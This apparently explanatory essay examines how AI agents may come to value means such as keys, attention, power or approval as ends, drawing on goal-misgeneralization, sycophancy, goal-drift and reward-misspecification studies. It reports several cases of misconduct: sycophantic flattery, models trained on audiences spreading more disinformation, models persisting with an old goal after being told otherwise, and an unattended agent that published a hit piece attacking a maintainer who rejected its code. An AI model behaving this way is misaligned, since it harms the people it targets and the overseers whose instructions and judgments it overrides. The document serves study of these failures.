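The experiment does not show whether the agent wanted keys for their own sake. It might have valued keys only for opening chests and failed to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. Its network also kept no memory of earlier frames, so it could not have worked out during an episode that keys had become less useful. Levels with no chests would be more informative, because even an agent that cannot count might notice that there is nothing to open. Koch and colleagues claim only that describing the agent as a key collector helps to predict what it does, which is Dennett's standard for having a goal.

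### Stored value and behaviour can part ways

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that an agent may not always pursue what it has learned to value. Each agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a connected critic, which estimated the value of each state. The critic guided the policy's training but did not choose actions.

Koch and colleagues trained such an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Across 950 images, the critic likewise gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

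They then made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the actual agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

So a high stored value for attention would not prove that the recruiting agent seeks attention. Its policy might have learned something cruder, such as posting a message every morning. An agent could also keep posting after its estimate of attention's value had fallen to zero, if nobody retrained the policy.

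### How often the means has to fail in training

A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the CoinRun result and found that modest variety in training could prevent it. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level then found coins placed anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests game to measure how much variety an agent needs in training. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. A small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, so 7 of the keys were useless. They varied this share from one level in 100,000 to one in 10, and tested the agents only on levels with more keys than chests.

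With standard training, the agents overvalued keys until about 10% of the training levels had more keys than chests. In a simpler game, in which a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore depends on the task, and it seems to be higher if the agent has to learn when a means stops being useful.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why an agent may learn so little from rare exceptions. Suppose the agent scores between 0 and 1 on each level, and the means is useless in 1% of levels. A policy that always pursues the means might score 0 on those levels and perfectly on the rest, which would put its average at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore end with this policy. The theorem proves only that this can happen, and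 how likely it is depends on which policies the learning method tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. A second program, called the adversary, keeps picking the levels with the most regret. Levels where the agent ignores chests to collect useless keys have high regret, so the agent has to play more of them. They prove that a policy close to the best possible under this objective cannot pursue the wrong goal in a way that greatly lowers its score on the right one.

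In practice, the method requires the best possible score on each level. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most flexible adversary prevented the error in every game, even when only one level in 100,000 revealed it. When they estimated it from the best score the agent had achieved on the level, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the keys and chests game. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and hid how much the agent was losing.

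This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to prevent promotion in the recruiting agent. The designer could include towns where publicity brings no donors, but measuring the agent's regret there would require knowing how many donors a better agent would have found. The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable in these unusual cases.

Language models may bring such attachments to a new task. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key that opened nothing, perhaps because keys had been useful elsewhere.

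### Motivation drift

Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), use the term "motivation drift" for a change in what an agent wants, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. They explain it by the same principle as the clicker. Any sight, sound or abstract concept that an agent learns to associate with coming reward becomes rewarding in itself, which is how people come to pursue money. The neuroscientist Read Montague has called this ability humanity's superpower, but it also leads people to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

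One way to stop the drift is to write the goal into the agent and forbid anything else from acquiring value. The agent would then have to work through the whole chain, from attention to the appeal to the donor, each time it made a decision. Herd and colleagues point out that people seem to reason like this for only some of their decisions, since it takes far more computation than remembering what has worked before. An agent that had to predict the full consequences of every line of thought as well as every action could become impossibly slow.

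Hard-coding also worsens a problem that Herd and colleagues call representation drift. As an agent learns, its concepts change, and so does the meaning of any goal expressed in those concepts. One of their examples is an agent whose goal is to make diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. When it learns about quarks, it has to decide what now counts as a carbon atom. Human happiness is much harder to define, and an agent that began by helping people in ordinary ways might later conclude that giving them heroin fits its definition better.

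A hard-coded wish for recognition would be vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the recruiting agent must maximise the number of people who credit it with good work. It later learns that many people get their news from software that summarises articles and recommends charities. If its concept of "people who judge my work" widens to include these programs, it may start trying to impress them instead of donors, even though the wording of its goal has not changed.

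Herd and colleagues argue that the process that causes motivation drift also partly protects people from representation drift. Their example is a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it and who later loses their faith. A pure planner whose only goal was to obey God would stop helping. Many people keep helping and find new reasons to do so. On this account, helping the poor has acquired a value of its own through its long association with the original goal, so it continues after that goal is gone.

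The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has proposed building machines on a similar principle. If a great many concepts carry some motivational value, changing the meaning of one would shift the agent's behaviour only slightly. Promotion would then help to keep the agent stable, provided the promoted goals were good. It is fortunate when someone who loses their faith still wants to help the poor, but a leftover desire for publicity might not be a good thing.

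Value learned by association can also spread to imitations. Herd and colleagues describe an agent that values fluffy rabbits and decides to simulate them, because simulations are less trouble than real animals. An agent that has learned to value being noticed by people may also place some value on being noticed by automated accounts, since the two look much alike to the agent.

They conclude that designers face a dilemma, because letting value spread by association risks motivation drift, while fixing the goal by hand risks representation drift. They argue from human psychology and the logic of the designs, without an experiment to show how large either effect would be in a machine, and they call their conclusions uncertain. A simpler explanation of their lost-faith example is that the believer cared about poor people all along and religion was only one of several reasons for helping them.

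### Power for its own sake

Similar reasoning might apply to sub-goals that are useful for almost any task. In 2024 the AI researcher Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued that training could make an agent seek power for its own sake. His argument concerns how reward affects an agent that has repeatedly used the same means, while the theorem concerned agents that already have a goal and choose the best means to it.

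Turner argues that because people want AI systems to complete tasks independently and reliably, training will strengthen whatever behaviour does this. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or computing capacity. The agent will therefore seek power in many tasks, and training will repeatedly reward it for doing so. Turner thinks there is "a decent chance" that the parts of the network that training strengthens will then favour power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

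The last step is the weakest. An agent that seeks computing capacity because the task needs it may behave identically in training to one that seeks it regardless. Reward based on results strengthens both equally, so it gives no reason to expect the second agent over the first. There would have to be another reason, such as "get more capacity" being a simpler rule to learn than "get more capacity when the task calls for it". The key-collecting agent suggests that learning can favour the simpler rule, at least where the exceptions are rare.

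In a discussion of *Intrinsic Power Seeking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer gwern objected that intrinsic power seeking is no different from an ordinary instrumental goal. An agent that buys a little spare computing capacity in case something goes wrong is being prudent, like someone who takes out insurance, even if it can't say what the capacity is for. Every agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. One could say that a muscle "intrinsically desires" to contract, but its contractions still serve the person's purposes.

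A participant in the discussion passed on a paraphrase of Turner's reply, which was that the parts of the network are not little agents with desires. On this account, the agent as a whole would seek power without any larger plan that required it. Gwern said he did not understand this answer. Another participant suggested a middle position, in which the agent still treats power as a means but seeks too much of it because seeking it has usually worked.

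The disagreement is partly about words, but part of it could be tested. Suppose the agent learns that its spare capacity will disappear when the task ends and that nothing in the task can go wrong. A prudent agent would stop acquiring spare capacity, an agent with a mere bias would probably acquire less, and an agent that had come to want power for its own sake would continue. The original argument came with two predictions, that AI agents will be easy to steer towards seeking power and that they will seek it in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. These predictions do not distinguish between the three kinds of agent. Gwern thought both were already true of language models and were just what he would expect of flexible agents with useful rules of thumb.

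### From power to attention

Some of this argument about power also applies to attention, because reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before success. An agent that succeeds by being noticed will therefore become more likely to do what got it noticed.

However, fewer tasks require an audience. An agent that repairs software or checks accounts needs computing capacity and access to files, but it doesn't usually need anyone to notice it. Training on many kinds of task would therefore reward attention-seeking less often than power-seeking, and would include many cases where attention was useless. These cases would have the same effect as the levels with too many keys. With enough of them, the agent may learn to seek attention only when it helps.

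Attention also has more mixed effects than power. In the worked chain, attention always led to people hearing the appeal. Suppose instead that it leads to this 40% of the time, to a ban (value −1) 30% of the time, and to nothing the other 30%. Its average value then settles around 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.09, a tenth of what it was before. An agent trained under these conditions has little stored value for attention to carry into new situations.

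The argument is stronger for specialised agents. If a system were trained only to recruit donors, sell products or build a following, attention would help it in nearly every episode, as keys helped the maze agent. If its designers then stopped training it and gave it a task where publicity was useless, it might well keep seeking publicity. This could happen even without an error in the reward function, since the reward in the maze game was exactly what the designers intended.

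A learned taste for attention would also fall well short of a wish for recognition or fame. Training strengthens whatever distinguishes success from failure. If donors respond equally well to a message under any name, the reward doesn't favour getting the credit. To learn to want recognition, the agent would have to train in a setting where success depended on that particular agent being credited, as with the hospital's mailing list.

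There is no direct evidence for any of this. Koch and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used keys, coins and cheese in their experiments, and Turner's argument is theoretical. A suitable experiment would train agents in simulated towns and vary the share of towns in which being noticed leads to donors. The researchers would then remove that link in every town and compare agents that were still learning, agents with learning switched off, and planners told of the change. They would also have to block the agents' usual route to publicity, to rule out habit. To test whether an agent wants recognition, they could let a rival take the credit for the agent's successful appeal, keep the number of views and donors the same, and see whether the agent did anything about it.

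## Approval-seeking and talk of recognition in language models

Language models sometimes write as if they cared what others think of them. A model may praise a user's weak poem, apologise at length for a small mistake, or complain that nobody values its work. Such sentences alone don't show that the model has a goal, because at least three processes could produce them. The model may be imitating people who want approval or credit. Its makers may have trained it on ratings, which favour whatever the raters approve of. Or something in its context (the text available to it during the current task) may have given it the goal for the length of that task.

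These sources can act together, but they make different predictions:

| Source | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The behaviour appears before any training on ratings, and changes with the character the prompt describes | It stays the same whatever character the prompt describes |
| Ratings | It grows during training on ratings, and follows the raters' tastes | The model did it just as much before this training |
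| Context | It starts when a particular instruction or event enters the context, and stops when someone removes that text | It appears in a fresh conversation without that text |

Suppose the agent that recruits blood donors runs on a language model and starts ending its messages with "please tell people that I helped you". The blood service could clear the agent's notes, rewrite the description of its character, or give the task to an earlier version of the model that was not trained on ratings. More than one of these changes might reduce the requests, since training on ratings can also affect which character a model plays.

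### Playing a character who wants credit

Human writing is full of people who want approval, from job applicants to scientists who complain that a rival got the credit. To predict what such a person will write next, it helps to work out what they want. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model predicting the next word sometimes forms a rough representation of the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation affects what the model writes.

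Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, some believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, while 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for A articles, it wrote A statements 89% of the time.

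This model could write like an A author, but as a whole it held neither set of beliefs. A wish for credit could likewise be a property of the author the model has inferred. The experiment is only a toy, but Andreas also describes a 2017 study that trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in its network learned to track whether a review was favourable, and predicted the verdicts of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Nobody in either experiment looked for a representation of wanting credit, but researchers could use the same methods to look for one.

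In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to chatbots. A chatbot's prompt usually begins with a character description hidden from the user, and the model continues the conversation as that character might. The conversation can also change the character. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are stock characters in the text that models learn from. The unappreciated genius is another, so a user who insults a chatbot's work may prompt it to play that character.

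A model also need not settle on one character in advance. If it agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, the player may eventually give up and ask for the answer. If the player then regenerates the model's reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never chose an object, but kept open a range of possibilities that each answer narrowed. One can run the same test when a chatbot says it has always wanted to be famous. If the regenerated reply often says that it prefers a quiet life, the first answer probably didn't reflect a settled wish.

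Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model, one without training on ratings, has no true voice behind its characters. This may not hold for a trained assistant, whose answers are often more consistent, but consistency would not rule out role-play, since a clearly described character also gives consistent answers. They mention that a model playing twenty questions could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. An agent that keeps a file about its own personality could commit to a character in the same way. If that agent can also send emails, they think it matters less whether it is acting for itself or only playing someone who does, and anyone it emails in search of praise receives the message in both cases.

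### Whether stated preferences are stable

If a model played a new character in every conversation, its stated preferences should be inconsistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and a list of 500 outcomes. Each model had to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and measured the strength of each preference by how often the model chose one outcome over the other.

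They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because answers vary, their model gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

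A single function of this kind explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

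The results are evidence against the idea that the answers are random, but weaker evidence against the role-play account, because a model that always played the same assistant would also have coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar preferences, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. That is roughly what we would expect if the models were imitating that text. A better test would be to describe a different character in the prompt and measure the preferences again.

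The method also hides some instability. A model that always answers "A" picks each option 50% of the time once the order is swapped, so it looks indifferent between the options when it is only responding to their position. Different ways of asking can also produce conflicting answers. The forced choices implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this when asked outright. It is unclear which answer reflects the model's preferences.

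One of their tests could help separate ends from means. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

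Their case studies covered topics such as politics, money and power, but not fame. To extend the test, one could tell a model that an agent fills the blood bank 70% of the time if it becomes well known and 20% of the time if it stays unknown, then reverse the two figures. If the model rates fame only as a means, its preference should reverse too. This would still test only the model's answers, which could describe fame as only a means because a modest assistant would answer that way.

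### What ratings reward

Training on ratings can turn a slight taste among the raters into a strong habit in the model. The common method starts from an assumption about how people choose between two answers. If the answers x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), then

P(a rater prefers x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering comment on a poem to a frank one. The reward that fits their choices is then higher for flattery by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

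The makers next train the model to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. If the model used to give both comments equally often and λ is 0.1, it will now flatter 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as often as it is frank. It will flatter 98% of the time, although four raters in ten wanted the frank comment.

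This is one way training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The same calculation can be used to test whether the ratings caused it. If 60% of the raters had preferred the frank comment, the trained model would be frank 98% of the time. A model that had learned flattery only from human writing would not follow the raters' preferences so closely.

Raters don't need to know which model wrote a comment, so this kind of training rewards approval but not recognition. Requests for credit in a model's output would lower its reward if the raters found them tiresome.

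### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens when models learn from an audience's choices. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks, which were selling a product, campaigning for a political candidate, and posting about a news story. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 fictional people, each with their own biography.

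For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. The audience members gave their thoughts on both and chose one. In the simpler training method, the researchers discarded the losing message and trained the model to write more like the winner. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict each audience member's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product.

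After training with text feedback, the models beat their untrained versions in between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and the task. The share of messages with problems usually rose too:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
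| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The increases happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media. That is the largest change in the table, but more than 95% of the posts still contained no detected disinformation.

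Some of the paper's headline comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. Its summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Results within a single model are mixed. With the simpler method, Qwen's sales messages won only 50.1% of contests against the untrained version, yet misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 14 messages in a thousand. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Training a model to win an audience's approval can therefore make it less truthful, but it doesn't always do so, and falsehood doesn't always help the model win.

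A simulated audience may also choose differently from real people. El and Zou checked this in one setting by showing people pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

The experiment is useful evidence about where approval-seeking comes from because it compares the same model before and after training. The changes must come from the training, although the model could already write the kinds of text it learned to produce more often. Like ordinary ratings, the audience's choices rewarded approval but not recognition. Text feedback did teach the models to predict what an audience thinks, which an agent that wants approval would need to do. But a salesman also needs to predict opinions, whether or not he wants approval.

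### Selected for approval, or seeking it?

A model whose training favoured approved answers need not be trying to get approval. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes a model's behaviour as the result of many patterns inside it, some of which may be motivations. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, so we should expect to find patterns that cause their own selection.

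Many motivations meet this condition. Suppose raters have rewarded the recruiting agent for warm messages to donors. The agent might write warmly because it wants people to approve of its work. It might want a high reward and treat approval as the way to get it. It might have a habit of writing warmly, with no aim beyond the message. Or it might want something else, and write what the raters like so that its makers won't change it. If all four motivations produce the same messages in training, selection alone cannot favour one over another, which was also the weak point in Turner's argument about power.

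The difference can matter a great deal after training. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, agents that behaved almost identically in training can behave very differently once in use, depending on what motivated them. Changes to the recruiting agent's situation should bring this out:

| Change | Wants approval | Wants reward | Has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readers now dislike warmth | Writes more coolly | Writes more coolly if the readers' opinions still affect its reward | Stays warm |
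| Nobody will ever read or rate the message | Has no reason to be warm | Has no reason to be warm | Stays warm |
| The agent can enter its own rating, and nobody will see it | Has no reason to do so | Enters a high rating | Has no reason to do so |

The table leaves out the agent with a hidden aim because that agent's behaviour depends on the aim and on whether it thinks its makers are watching. A language model may also suspect that the scenario is a test. An agent that wants to be useful would also write more coolly for readers who dislike warmth, so the first change does not separate wanting approval from wanting to help. A scenario that separates them would need someone who will be pleased by bad advice and annoyed by good advice, such as a donor who is too ill to give blood but wants to hear that it's safe.

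A habit is probably enough to explain flattery in today's chatbots. In El and Zou's simpler method, training only made winning messages more likely, and a model could learn from it without representing anyone's approval as a goal. But this does not rule out that a model trained on ratings could come to want approval, since training would select for a model that wanted it just as strongly as for one that flattered out of habit.

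The selection model leaves out how an agent's own reflection affects what it wants, which the clarification describes as the model's most important omission. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raises another problem with the model, that some agents may keep learning after their release. Customers would then also be selecting these agents' motivations, and they might reward an agent for being liked even if its makers had not.

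### When an earlier goal persists in the context

An agent can also acquire a goal from its context and fail to give it up. Researchers call a gradual departure from the instructed goal "goal drift". Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked partly for early signs of promotion, where an AI adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. They call this intrinsification.

The researchers made language models the managers of a simulated investment fund. In the most relevant setting, they told the agent that the fund's real goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but that the agent should first maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It was then supposed to buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The agent had to check the fund's size and notice for itself when to switch. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and then watched the agent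 for ten more steps.

They measured drift in two ways, as buying the wrong stocks and as failing to sell them. Both measures compare the agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift in buying was 0.2.

The four models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's buying did not drift in any of 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 steps, and its selling fell only slightly short in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. All four drifted more after longer profit phases, and they were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more and more of the wrong ones.

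Arike and colleagues then tried to find out why the agents drifted. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They also kept the messages the agent received but replaced its own replies with random strings. The more random replies there were, the worse the agent did afterwards, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

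At the end of runs in which the agents had also received emails and news stories in favour of profit, the researchers asked them to state their goal. GPT-4o mini named something close to the old or competing goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini may have taken on a new goal, or it may equally have described the goal that best fitted the preceding text, as an observer would.

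The emails came from dissatisfied investors and employees, and they caused more drift when they appealed to values that developers train models to have. For example, telling the agent that higher profits would help pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand. An agent that gives in to such an email may want the writer's approval, or it may have concluded that the writer is right about what would help. Arike and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. One could do so by letting the agent help the pension funds without the writer finding out.

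A follow-up with newer models, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simpler score based on what the fund holds at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3. When emails and news stories pushed against a single fixed goal, drift stayed close to 0 for 30 steps in every newer model, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

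Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering generally did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 steps on an instrumental goal and 10 more after it should have switched. After taking over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced the drift to 0 within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

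An agent that names the right goal and buys the right stocks hasn't adopted the old goal as an end, even if it still holds stocks it bought for that goal. Unclear instructions may also have caused some of the failure. GPT-5-mini, for instance, did much better when it was told explicitly that the whole budget included stocks it already held.

Another experiment gave a model one goal for 15 steps and then rewrote the original instruction to give it the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the first goal. For the standard Claude model, the record of its past actions evidently outweighed the new instruction, but the version that reasons briefly before answering usually switched.

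An agent told to gain 10,000 followers and then recruit donors could fail in the same way. By the time it reached 10,000, its context would be full of examples of itself seeking followers, and it might continue. If those examples were the cause, restarting it with a short summary of the task should stop the behaviour. If a new copy with an empty context also sought followers, the cause would have to be its training. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in a prompt, and their agents chose between just two kinds of stock, so we can infer little from their results about how often this would happen with a goal like fame.

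### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent appeared to take offence when a software maintainer rejected its code. Willison (2026) describes how the agent, MJ Rathbun, used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun to offer a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then published a blog post about him and linked to it in the discussion. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had turned down the code because its author was an AI.

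Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, and he had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent doing it. They later decided the improvement was not worth having. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

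The agent's operator came forward anonymously soon afterwards and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the changes, blog frequently about its work and document its dealings with others on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with a few words such as "respond how you want". The operator denied having requested the post or seen it in advance, and claimed that the only instruction given after people reacted badly was to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator apologised but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

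The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work unattended and keeps its personality in a text file. The file described the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God", and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back, and not stand down when right. The agent was also encouraged to edit the file. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written part of its own personality.

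The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post 8 hours into that stretch, which suggests that a program was running it. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. Nobody has been able to verify the operator's story or the file.

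If the agent did act alone, it may have wanted others to recognise it as a good programmer and struck back out of wounded pride when Shambaugh refused. It may instead have been imitating the many angry posts on the internet by programmers whose work someone has rejected. A model playing a programming god who never backs down might well write another. The operator also switched between models from several companies. If the same combative manner persisted across them, the file would explain it better than any one model's training, though the public record does not show which model wrote the post.

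The post may also have been an attempt to get the agent's code accepted. Its job was to get fixes into scientific software, which the maintainers had to approve, and shaming a maintainer is a way to pressure him, though a poor one. In that case, the agent cared about its reputation only so far as it helped get the code in. More simply, the agent may have written about the refusal because it was following instructions to blog about its work and record its dealings on GitHub. Ratings are the least likely source of the personal attack, since most raters would presumably mark one down.

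A researcher could test these readings by running many copies of the agent on a private imitation of GitHub. Some copies would have the same file without the lines about being important and not standing down. Others would learn that no post could change the decision. For a third group, the maintainer would accept the code but credit it to someone else. An agent that wanted recognition would have a reason to complain about this, but one that cared only about getting its code accepted would not. An agent playing a proud programmer would probably complain too, so the researcher would also have to give some copies a modest character and see whether they still asked for the credit.

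## When designers reward a means as if it were the end

An agent told to blog about its work will blog whether or not that helps the work. Designers who train an agent by reward can create a similar problem if they reward a step that matters to them only because of what it leads to. For example, the blood service might reward its recruiting agent for every newspaper interview because interviews have brought in donors. Unlike the maze agent that hoarded keys, which had the right reward but learned a poor rule from it, the recruiting agent would have the wrong reward, so more training would make it better at getting interviews but not necessarily at recruiting donors.

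Here a means becomes an end when it passes from the designer to the agent. Publicity is an instrumental goal for the blood service and a terminal goal for the agent, though neither has changed what it wants. Designers reward sub-goals because an agent that is rarely rewarded learns slowly. Sutton and Barto warn against this in their textbook, since the agent might achieve the sub-goals without achieving the real goal.

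Marklund and colleagues construct a simple case in which rewarding an agent for promising intermediate steps does serious harm. They also describe the more hopeful view that such an agent might work through a task much as a person would, and that the harm would be small.

### The agent that stays in the newspapers

Their three-state case translates easily to the recruiting agent. Ordinary work has a reward of 0, publicity has a reward of −1 because interviews take time, and a filled donor drive has a reward of 20. At each step the agent chooses to move on or to stay. Choosing to move on from ordinary work leads to publicity with a probability of only 0.01, since newspapers seldom want a story. Moving on from publicity always fills a drive, and after a filled drive the agent always returns to ordinary work.

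The blood service wants the highest long-run average reward per step, so the agent should always move on. One cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them ordinary work, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step. The worst policy is to reach publicity and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

Suppose the designer gives publicity a reward of 1 and gets everything else right. The cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in publicity earns 1 a step. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore gives interviews for ever and never fills another drive, which is the worst possible policy by the blood service's own standard.

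A much smaller reward would have the same effect. If publicity has a reward of x, staying is better when

x > (x + 20) / 102

which means that x is more than about 0.198. That is one hundredth of the reward for a filled drive. Since the true figure is −1, the designer has to overrate publicity by about 1.2, on a scale that runs from −1 to 20.

Patience makes this error worse. When publicity has a reward of 1, an agent that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step still takes the reward of 20 that is one step away. A more patient agent, with a factor above about 0.96, stays in publicity.

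### Mixing reward with value

A designer who rewards publicity has confused its reward with its value, which is the total reward expected from that state onwards. Over an endless run that total would be infinite, so Marklund and colleagues count only the reward above the long-run average. An agent that starts in publicity rather than ordinary work avoids about 100 steps of waiting. The average reward per step is about 0.186, so the value of publicity is about 18.6 higher than that of ordinary work.

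They say that a proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k are there because rescaling or shifting all the rewards does not change which policy is best. With β = 0.1, the recruiting agent's rewards look like this:

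| State | True reward | Value compared with ordinary work | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publicity | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Drive filled | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The proxy's rewards for the filled drive and ordinary work are nearly correct, but its reward for publicity is almost 1, the value that trapped the agent above. In this example, the agent starts to stay in publicity once β exceeds about 0.06.

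Their first theorem generalises the example to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving ordinary work is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy will earn −1 a step. For β = 0.1, the proof guarantees this when the final reward is above 900 and the chance is below about 0.033. These thresholds are cautious, since the recruiting agent went wrong with a final reward of only 20.

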